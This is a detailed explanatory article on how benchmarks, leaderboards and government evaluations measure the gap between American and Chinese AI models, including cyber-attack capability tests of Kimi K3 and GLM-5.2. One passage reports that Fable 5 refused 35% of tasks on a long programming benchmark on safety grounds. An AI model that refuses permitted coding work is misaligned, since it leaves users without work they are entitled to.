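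Brand and Lambert also criticised the way CAISI ran the tests. A model that does long tasks needs a harness, the program that lets it run commands, read files and try again. CAISI used a simple harness with a fixed token budget for every model. Programmers use richer harnesses such as Claude Code, and AI developers train their models to work in them. Brand and Lambert argue that simple harnesses make models look unable to move software from one programming language to another, though the programming tool Bun had just been moved from Zig to Rust with a million lines of changes.

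CAISI's precautions address some of this. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick tests because V4 did badly on them. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. CAISI also scored every model the same way on ARC-AGI-2, so its choice of scoring method affects the comparison less than the absolute scores.

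The objection to the harness is harder to dismiss, because GPQA is a multiple-choice science test and reproducing its result is little evidence that the harness suited V4 on long programming jobs. A better harness would probably raise every model's score, but it is unclear whether V4 or GPT-5.5 would gain more. Brand thinks open models are closer to the closed frontier than Lambert does.

### How Epoch builds its index

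Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a much wider set of tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind funded that paper and two of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch runs the index independently.

CAISI can run every test itself, while Epoch mostly uses scores that others have published. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Overlaps in which models were tested on which benchmarks make up for the missing scores. Suppose an old model and a middling one both have scores on an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both have scores on a hard test. The middling model connects the other two, which share no test, so the program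 can place all three on one scale.

The formula, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, differs from CAISI's in two ways:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is now the difficulty of a whole benchmark instead of a single task. The added α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the slope is 0.08, and a model's expected score rises from 49% to 59% when its ECI rises from 145 to 150. On ARC-AGI, the slope is 0.21, and the same ECI increase raises the expected score from 48% to 72%. Unlike a difference on CAISI's scale, an ECI difference therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed change in odds.

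The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. A model needs at least four results between 10% and 90% to receive a score, because results near either end are weak evidence of its ability. The program that fits the index also produces a range of plausible scores for each model.

Like CAISI, Epoch assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues concede that this "is of course not the case", but the simplification works fairly well. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. Even benchmarks from different fields have a median correlation of 0.68.

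The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' method predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses "Claudiness" to mean what remains of benchmark scores after removing general capability. If Chinese labs specialised to the same extent, their overall score could hide a strength or weakness that matters to a particular buyer.

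The sources of the data can also bias the index. Some results come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report results good or bad. It also warns that developers of open-weight models may optimise harder for benchmarks, so the index could understate how far these models lag. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, notes that Epoch uses a model's best result on each benchmark from any setting in which it was tested. This favours models tested in many settings, and may therefore favour the well-known American ones.

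### Counting the lag day by day

To compare the two countries, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one ECI point of each other as equal. Epoch repeats this for every day with scores for both countries. For 2023 to 2025, it found a mean lag of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

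The end of 2025 shows how the rule works. On 24 September, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max became the best Chinese model, with a score of 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, was more than one point better, at 146.8. The lag on 24 September was therefore 161 days, the time since o3's release. No Chinese model beat Qwen3-Max before the end of the year, so by 31 December the lag had grown to 259 days, or about eight and a half months, although neither model's score had changed.

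| Date in 2025 | Best Chinese score | Best American score | Difference | Lag under Epoch's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | 145.3 (Qwen3-235B-Thinking) | 147.4 (Grok 4) | 2.2 | 100 days |
| 24 September | 145.3 (Qwen3-Max) | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 4.7 | 161 days |
| 31 December | 145.3 (Qwen3-Max) | 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 8.7 | 259 days |

Chinese labs made almost no progress on the index over these five months, and the lag grew by one day each day. American labs improved a great deal, but this did not affect the lag. If they had released nothing after o3, the lag on 31 December would still have been 259 days, but the score gap would have been only 1.5 points.

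The one-point tolerance also means that a small change in score can shift the lag by months. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point higher, Epoch would have counted it as equal to o3. The next better American model was xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July, so the lag on 31 December would have been 175 days instead of 259. Half a point is far less than the uncertainty in the score. Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, and its scores can shift slightly whenever it adds new results, even for models nobody has retested.

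More generally, small differences between models can be errors introduced by the statistical fitting. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated benchmark results under 18,000 sets of conditions and tried four ways of fitting item response models. Unlike school exams, which usually have many students and fairly few questions, AI benchmarks have few models and very many questions, and the models' abilities are often close together. Under such conditions, the fitting methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes ranked models unreliably. A gap of half an ECI point between two strong models could easily be an error of this kind. CAISI's 460-point gap is much harder to attribute to such an error, though its fit used only 35 models.

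*How far behind are open models* measures the gap on individual benchmarks instead of using combined scores. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the time between a closed model first passing a threshold and an open model passing the same one. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, so each counts as a gap of 4.3 months. That figure stays the same however long DeepSeek then takes to release a better model. The drawback is that the method leaves out thresholds no open model has reached yet.

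The two kinds of lag suit different purposes. A lab estimating how long it can charge a premium for a new capability can use the lag on the day a rival catches up, which shows how quickly rivals matched earlier capabilities. Epoch's daily figure is more useful to a company choosing a Chinese model today, because it shows how long ago American models passed that model's level. Epoch's seven-month mean includes the days spent waiting for the next Chinese release, so it is longer than the typical lag on release days.

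### One model with two lags

The lag also depends on the kind of work. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI fitted one set of scores for overall capability and another for cyber tasks alone. It found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber tasks. CAISI dates GLM-5.2's open-weight release to 16 June 2026, so the model was about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cyber tasks.

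Despite the shorter lag, GLM-5.2 scored well below the best American models on cybersecurity tests. It solved 39% of the puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack, it scored 21%, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. American models had improved so quickly at hacking that a model that matched February's best was far behind by June. For people defending computer networks, the difference in scores may matter more than the number of months.

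CAISI ran the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capability. The public versions block some requests, including some from people with legitimate reasons. For those users, the practical gap in cyber work may be smaller than the measured one.

CAISI's estimate of China's lag fell from eight months with V4 to six with GLM-5.2, but CAISI changed the tests between the two assessments. The July assessment, of GLM-5.2, left out abstract reasoning, where V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench. Both models took eight of the same benchmarks. Their scores were within about two percentage points of each other on seven of them, and GLM-5.2 was 7 points ahead on the eighth, CTF-Archive-Diamond. Yet CAISI matched V4 to an American model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 to one from December. The new set of tests may account for much of that difference.

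Results can also be out of date by the time they are published. CAISI (2026) finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. A quicker joint assessment with the British government's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed on 23 July. It placed K3 on the same cyber scale using only the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, so K3's estimate has a wider margin of error than the other models'. A simulated attack on a company network gave results consistent with ExploitBench. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

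## Checking leaderboard places and developers' own scores

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after Z.ai released the model. Claims that a new model has caught up usually appear within a day or two of release, so they rest mostly on the developer's own scores and the first leaderboard places.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

The best-known public leaderboard, Arena, ranks models by popular vote. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. By 8 April 2026 visitors had cast more than 3.5 million votes, according to MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026).

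A model's plain share of wins would depend on which opponents it happened to meet. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank sports teams. The chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400)),

where A and B are the two models' scores. This is CAISI's formula in different units, with the opponent's ability in place of a task's difficulty. As with Epoch's index, Arena can compare two models that have never met, as long as other models connect them. A model that leads by 100 points wins 64% of the votes, and one that leads by 400 points wins 91%.

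Voters choose the answer they like better, and they often can't check whether it is correct. Many prompts are also easy enough for any good model to answer well. Suppose the better of two models wins half the votes on easy prompts and 61% on hard ones. If voters send equal numbers of each, it wins 55.5% overall, which understates its advantage on hard prompts.

New models also have uncertain scores. Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), require at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the margin of error is about 21 points in either direction.

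### The 2.7% lead

The *AI Index Report 2026*, part of a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. The 2.7% figure comes from Arena, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the ByteDance model's score.

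That percentage is arbitrary because Arena scores have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change the votes the formula predicts, but it would cut the American lead to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would raise the lead to 8.4%. Dividing CAISI's scores the same way would put GPT-5.5 ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 58%.

The difference in points does have a meaning. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer Claude's answer about 55.6% of the time. Stanford HAI's other Arena comparisons convert in the same way:

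| Comparison | Lead in points | Stanford HAI's percentage | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US over China, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 50.7% |
| US over China, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
| Closed over open-weight, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed over open-weight, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| Closed over open-weight, March 2026 | 49 | 3.3% or 3.4% | 57% |

Stanford HAI gives the last gap as 3.3% in its summary and 3.4% in the main text. Dividing the gap by the higher score gives 3.3%, and dividing it by the lower score gives 3.4%.

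Few people would notice a 56 to 44 split after a handful of chats, so it is fair to say that users like the answers of the two countries' best models almost equally. But these preferences are weak evidence of how well the models handle long programming jobs or hacking, where CAISI found large differences weeks later.

A rank can mislead in the opposite direction. In MUFG's list for 8 April, the best Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM 5.1, was 14th. The 13 entries above it came from four American companies: Anthropic and xAI had four each, Google had three and OpenAI had two. Several were the same model with different settings. If each company counted once, Z.ai would have been fifth. Stanford HAI found the four American companies within 22 points of one another in March, and when scores are that close, a small difference can lower a model's rank by many places.

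Press reports don't always say where the 2.7% comes from. Fortune's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the 39 Arena points along with the percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called it a performance gap without mentioning Arena, and combined it with a second percentage from a different test.

### Bloomberg Intelligence's falling percentage

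The second figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. Its analyst Robert Lea put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 15% early in 2026 and about 9% in May. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported the June figure. The gap fell to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

The series uses LiveBench, a benchmark that scores models on questions, puzzles and other tasks. 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report, gives the scores behind the latest figure, 81.1 for V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of either score, which rounds to 3%.

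LiveBench scores run from 0 to 100, so this percentage is at least well defined. DeepSeek's score was 97% of Anthropic's. The percentage depends on how hard the questions are, so it doesn't mean that DeepSeek's model was 3% less capable. If LiveBench doubled in length by adding questions that both models answered perfectly, the scores would become 90.6 and 91.7, and the gap would shrink to 1.3% although neither model had changed.

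The gap looks larger when measured by points lost. V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 points and the leader lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more. A company that pays people to find and correct a model's mistakes may care more about that 14% than about the 3% gap in points scored.

Neither percentage can be converted into months without a history of scores. The similarity between Bloomberg's 6% for June and CAISI's six months for GLM-5.2, also a June model, is a coincidence. The ranking also looks less even than the 3% suggests. V4.1 Flash was sixth on LiveBench, and Chinese developers had three of the top 15 models. Lea warned that such rankings change. Meta and Moonshot both released new flagship models later in October, so the 3% describes an earlier set of models.

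### Composite indexes and saturated tests

A single benchmark can favour one kind of work, so the testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several into its Intelligence Index. The mix of tests changes over time, so scores from different versions can't be compared directly. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) lists seven tests, mostly exam questions in science and mathematics and short programming problems. By July 2026, software agents and coding made up 58% of the index, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

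The blogger scaling01 objects that Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its index by hand and ignores how difficult each test is, so a point gained on an easy test can count as much as a point on a hard one. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead estimates each test's difficulty from the results. But scaling01 accepts that the Artificial Analysis ranking agrees well with users' experience and treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. On that reading, a near tie is quite informative for someone buying a model for routine office and coding work, but less so for a government worried about dangerous capabilities.

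Test makers have to replace old benchmarks when the best models all score near the maximum, which is called saturation. According to crypto.news' *Stanford 2026 AI Index* (2026), the leading American models in 2023 were 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points ahead of the leading Chinese ones on widely used tests that included MMLU, MATH and HumanEval. By the end of 2024, the gaps on those three tests were 0.3, 1.6 and 3.7 points, respectively.

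Chinese models had improved a great deal by then, but part of the fall in the gap came from scores nearing 100%. Suppose one model has three times another's odds of answering any question correctly. On a test where the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores 75%. If both improve equally until the weaker model scores 95%, the stronger one scores about 98%. The gap has shrunk from 25 points to about 3, though the advantage in odds is the same. In a composite index, each test on which both models score near 100% narrows the gap in total scores.

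Faulty questions can further lower the highest score a model can reach, since a model can't reliably score on a question whose official answer is wrong. Stanford HAI reports error rates of up to 42% on widely used benchmarks, but its chart labels the numbers "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If it means that here, the error rate of the whole test would be much lower.

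### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena votes and 243 models to see whether some companies had an unfair advantage. It found that Arena let developers test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 such versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year.

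Choosing the best of many scores selects for luck as well as quality. If a lab tests 27 equally good versions of a model with 1,000 votes each, the top score will probably be about 20 points too high by chance alone. Singh and colleagues ran a small test of this by submitting the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That 38-point gap is almost as large as the American lead over China in March 2026.

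Arena, then called LMArena, disputed much of the paper. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped. It also argued that any advantage from luck shrinks as a released model collects new votes. It estimated that a lab that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would then fall towards zero.

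Singh and colleagues had estimated a larger effect by simulation, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, objects that the researchers drew random numbers around an average of 1,200 instead of simulating votes, so the result depended on how much variation they assumed. Arena's 11 points is the better estimate for luck alone, and it is less than a third of the 39-point lead.

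Real differences between versions don't disappear over time. A lab that can try 27 versions on voters will find one that they particularly like. Arena considers this useful because it helps developers and the public find the best model, but it can distort a comparison between countries if one side gets more attempts. Arena says that every developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows. Of the developers Singh and colleagues identified, Meta, Google and Amazon tested the most versions, so any bias in early 2025 probably favoured American models.

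Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own open-weight models on Arena. Their complaint about the treatment of open models depends partly on how those models are labeled. They estimated that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the site's data and open-weight models another 29.7%. Arena objected to the 8.9% figure and put the share for all open models at 40.9%, close to the researchers' combined 38.6%.

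Arena has since changed its rules. If it collected a model's votes before release, it now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers can still test several versions anonymously.

### Training for the test and pleasing the voters

Arena shares conversations with the developers of the models it tests, who can train on them. Singh and colleagues measured how much this might help by training a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

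Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI model as the judge, so the result doesn't show a comparable gain in human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores correlate closely with Arena scores, but this only partly answers the objection, because a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for one trained to do well on the test. The experiment does show that a lab can raise a score a lot without improving much else.

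Developers can train towards any public test and choose which test results to publish. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag at two months on the tests DeepSeek selected and eight months on CAISI's own selection, which gives an idea of how much the choice of tests can matter.

Voters also tend to favor long answers with headings and lists, and a lab can train its model to write them. Arena's "style control" includes length and formatting in its statistical model to estimate how the models would rank if their answers looked alike. Stanford HAI used scores with style control on, so formatting probably explains little of the 39 points. Friendliness and tone are harder to separate from quality. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place on Arena. It differed slightly from the version the public could use. According to Stanford HAI, Meta disputed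 accusations of tuning for rankings. Arena now requires a developer that wants a score published at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

### How much developers overstate their scores

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, tried to measure how self-reporting affects benchmark scores. It gathered results for 447 models and found 194 cases in which the developer and an independent tester had both published a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6).

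Some of the gap between developers' own scores and outside testers' results has honest explanations. A developer knows which settings and which harness suit its model, and may use more computing power on each question than an outside tester can afford. It may also publish its best run.

SPAR found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. If there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large 29% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that only Chinese labs inflate their results, but 194 comparisons spread over many labs and 15 benchmarks could easily miss a modest difference.

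SPAR also measured the gap between the two countries in three ways, using data up to 20 March 2026, and found an American lead of between 1.4% and 6.8%. These percentages have the same weaknesses as Stanford's and Bloomberg's, but the models were much the same in each case, so the nearly fivefold range comes mainly from the choice of method.

In the tables they publish at launch, developers often report their own test results for their model and copy rivals' scores from an independent leaderboard. An average overstatement of five points then favors the developer's own model, whereas it would cancel out if both sides reported their own scores.

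### Kimi K3 from several angles

Within about a week of Kimi K3's release in July 2026, there was evidence that it had beaten the best American models, nearly matched them and trailed them badly:

| Evaluation | Kimi K3 | Leading American result |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, building web pages | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57 | 60 (Fable 5) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, early estimate | 155.5 | 160 (Fable 5) |
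| ExploitBench | 32% | 76% (average of leading models) |
| Simulated network attack, average progress | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |

Moonshot described its model more modestly than many of the headlines did. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) says that K3's overall performance still trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that users will notice the difference. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that Moonshot claimed K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot had used those words about a single experiment, in which the models had up to 24 hours to speed up four pieces of code for graphics chips.

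The announcement includes results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* found that K3 came first on about seven.

A count of wins doesn't show how large they were. Six of K3's 12 wins over Fable 5 were by one point or less, including 34.8 to 34.7 on a spreadsheet test. Fable 5 won by almost 10 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects.

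Moonshot doesn't seem to have added rows to the table to make K3 look better. Five tests appear twice, once with tools such as a Python interpreter and once without, and K3 beat Fable 5 on only one of those ten rows. Three of the benchmarks are Moonshot's own, but K3 still beat Fable 5 on 10 of the remaining 32.

The testing conditions are a bigger concern. Moonshot ran the models in three different harnesses and took many of the rivals' scores from other sources. The effect of the harness can be checked in one case, the programming benchmark DeepSWE. K3 scored 67.5 there in Moonshot's harness and 67.3 in the official leaderboard's, so Moonshot's choice made almost no difference on that benchmark.

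K3's biggest win over Fable 5, by 42 to 35, was on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming jobs. Fable 5 sometimes refuses a request on safety grounds, and Anthropic's software then passes the work to the older Opus 4.8. Moonshot AI says on K3's Hugging Face page that this happened on 35% of the tasks and may have lowered Fable's score. These handoffs can't easily explain the whole gap, though, since Opus 4.8 alone scored 40. Moonshot had also adjusted the test to run on a particular Nvidia chip, so the scores may not match those from the official version.

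The choice of benchmarks matters too. Vision and agent tests make up 24 of the 35, and scaling01 points out that none covers hacking, biology or the use of very long documents, and none seriously tests mathematics. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

K3's clearest victory was on Arena's leaderboard for web pages, where visitors compare pages built by models. 凤凰网's *Kimi K3实测* (2026) reports that K3 led Fable 5 by 48 points. On Arena's usual scale, that means voters would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. Axios relied partly on a coding win of this kind when it announced that China had erased America's lead. But 48 points is only nine more than the gap between the two countries in March, which Stanford considers effectively no gap. Anyone who accepts Stanford's view can't treat K3's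 lead as a decisive win.

K3 scored three points below Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index and about level with Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis also found that K3 made up facts more often. The blogger scaling01 compared K3's index score with those of the American models just above and just below it, and estimated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. The same method gave 4.4 to 5.3 months with an early estimate of K3's Epoch score. The second range fits K3's poor mathematics result better, but it depends partly on Moonshot's own scores, and the Epoch estimate has a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2.

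### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on the kind of work that Moonshot's table left out. They used ExploitBench, the test of attacks on the Chrome browser that CAISI had also given GLM-5.2. A model gets credit for each stage it completes, from triggering a flaw to running its own code on the target machine. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

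The difference was greatest at the final stage, which gives an attacker control of the target. K3 never reached it, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. This suggests a difference in kind as well as degree, because an exploit that stops short of this stage is much less useful to an attacker.

In the second test, a model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got a little more than halfway on average, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best American models completed it in six and seven of their attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

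The assessment has several limits, most of which its authors state:

- They call the results preliminary and ran only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. With ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.
- The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a deliberate route for the attack. Success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-run company.
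- The American models ran with some safeguards off, as in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.
- Both tests measure hacking. A poor result doesn't cancel K3's win at building web pages, and a lab that trained little for cyberattacks could do badly here while matching its rivals elsewhere.

Even so, the gaps between 32% and 76%, and between zero and 20 complete exploits, are too large for small samples to explain. K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking in July 2026, regardless of its place on a general leaderboard. Critics of Chinese labs have suggested that distillation explains this unevenness.

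### Checking a new claim of parity

A reader can test most such claims in a few minutes:

1. Find the benchmark and both raw scores, and set any percentage aside. For Arena, convert the difference in points into a share of votes. A lead of 20 points is worth about 53%, 50 points about 57% and 100 points 64%.
2. Check who ran the tests. If a developer measured its own model and took its rivals' scores from an independent source, a lead of less than about five percentage points is weak evidence.
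3. Read the footnotes for different harnesses, refused requests and modified tests, and make sure that customers can use the version that was tested.
4. See what is missing. A table with no mathematics or cybersecurity can't support a claim about overall ability, and a test on which every model scores above 90% can't separate them.
5. Look for results on private or newly written tasks. If nobody has published any yet, treat the claim as provisional.
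6. Restate the claim with its task, rival and date. For Kimi K3, the headline about erasing America's lead would become: "In July 2026, Arena's voters preferred its web pages to Fable 5's about 57% of the time."

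## Judging whether the gap is growing or shrinking

Even a well-founded result for one model doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, 8.9 points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on Epoch AI's revised scores. The next day, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which cut the difference to 5.2 points and the lag, by Epoch's method of counting, from 7.1 months to 4.4.

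The lag drops with each record-setting Chinese release and grows daily in between, so it can shrink within 24 hours without anyone's research speeding up. A comparison of the lag on two dates therefore partly reflects how recently each side had released something.

### Trends instead of single releases

The blogger scaling01 tries to avoid this problem by fitting a line through each country's leading models and measuring the distance between the two lines. On the ECI, this method gave a lag of 6.1 months in July. The lag for Kimi K3 alone was shorter, at 4.4 to 5.3 months, because K3 scored above the trend of earlier Chinese models. If the next few Chinese models also lie above the old line, K3 marked a real change of pace. Fitted lines are slow to show such a change, so they could understate the progress of a country that has just sped up.

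Another solution is to look at regular intervals. This table applies Epoch's rule to its revised scores:

| Date | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Difference in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | 147.5 (o3-pro) | 144.8 (Qwen3-235B-Thinking) | 2.7 | 3.5 months |
| 31 October 2025 | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 145.0 (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) | 5.3 | 6.5 months |
| 31 January 2026 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 148.2 (Kimi K2.5) | 6.9 | 5.8 months |
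| 30 April 2026 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 151.0 (Kimi K2.6) | 10.7 | 5.4 months |
| 31 July 2026 | 162.5 (Fable 5) | 157.3 (Kimi K3) | 5.2 | 4.9 months |

The revisions are large enough to change how models rank. Epoch has lowered Qwen3-Max's score from 145.3 to 143.8. Qwen3-Max was the leading Chinese model of late 2025 on the older scores, but it now ranks behind a DeepSeek model released five days later.

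With so few points, the choice of starting date can determine whether the gap appears to grow or shrink. The gap nearly doubled between July 2025 and July 2026, but it was 7.3 points on 30 April 2025, so measuring from that date would show that it shrank. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper from SCSP, a Washington think tank that studies technological competition, describes "rapid convergence" on the ECI. Its readings from an Epoch chart fall from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rise to 9 by November 2025. In those readings, the convergence ended with DeepSeek's R1, which cut the gap from about 9.5 points to 3 in a single day on Epoch's revised scores.

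Averaging over every day removes most of this arbitrariness. The gap on Epoch's revised scores averaged 6.2 points from August 2025 to January 2026. It averaged 8.7 points from February to July 2026, even with Kimi K3 included. Over the same periods, the average lag rose only slightly, from 5.6 to 6.0 months.

### How a steady lag can go with a growing gap

The two averages are compatible, because each month of lag is worth more points when the leader improves faster. If the leader improves at a steady rate, then roughly

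gap in points = lag in years × points gained per year.

Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 points at the faster one. A country that is seven months behind now has to improve more than twice as fast as before to keep the lag from growing.

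A gap of several points can make a considerable difference to benchmark scores. Using Epoch's estimated slope for ARC-AGI, if a model solves half the tasks, a rival 6.2 points ahead solves about 79%, and one 8.7 points ahead solves about 86%.

Growth looks even steeper when measured by the length of the tasks that models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(7/3.6), or nearly four, in seven months. If the leader had a time horizon of 24 hours, a follower seven months behind would have one of about six hours. If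 time horizons doubled every seven months instead, the follower's would be 12 hours.

The growing gap matters most to people who need the hardest work done and to governments worried about what the best models can do. Someone whose longest task takes an hour could use either the stronger or the weaker model.

### The British study of open models

In hacking, the gap measured in months has shrunk. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, put recent open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

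AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Someone with a technical background and little security experience could do eighteen of them, while eight required ten or more years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

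The second kind of test was a cyber range, or simulated network. On the 32-step range that AISI later used to test Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had never been at the frontier in hacking.

AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The 2025 figure came from internal tests, so the improvement is harder for outsiders to check than the 2026 result.

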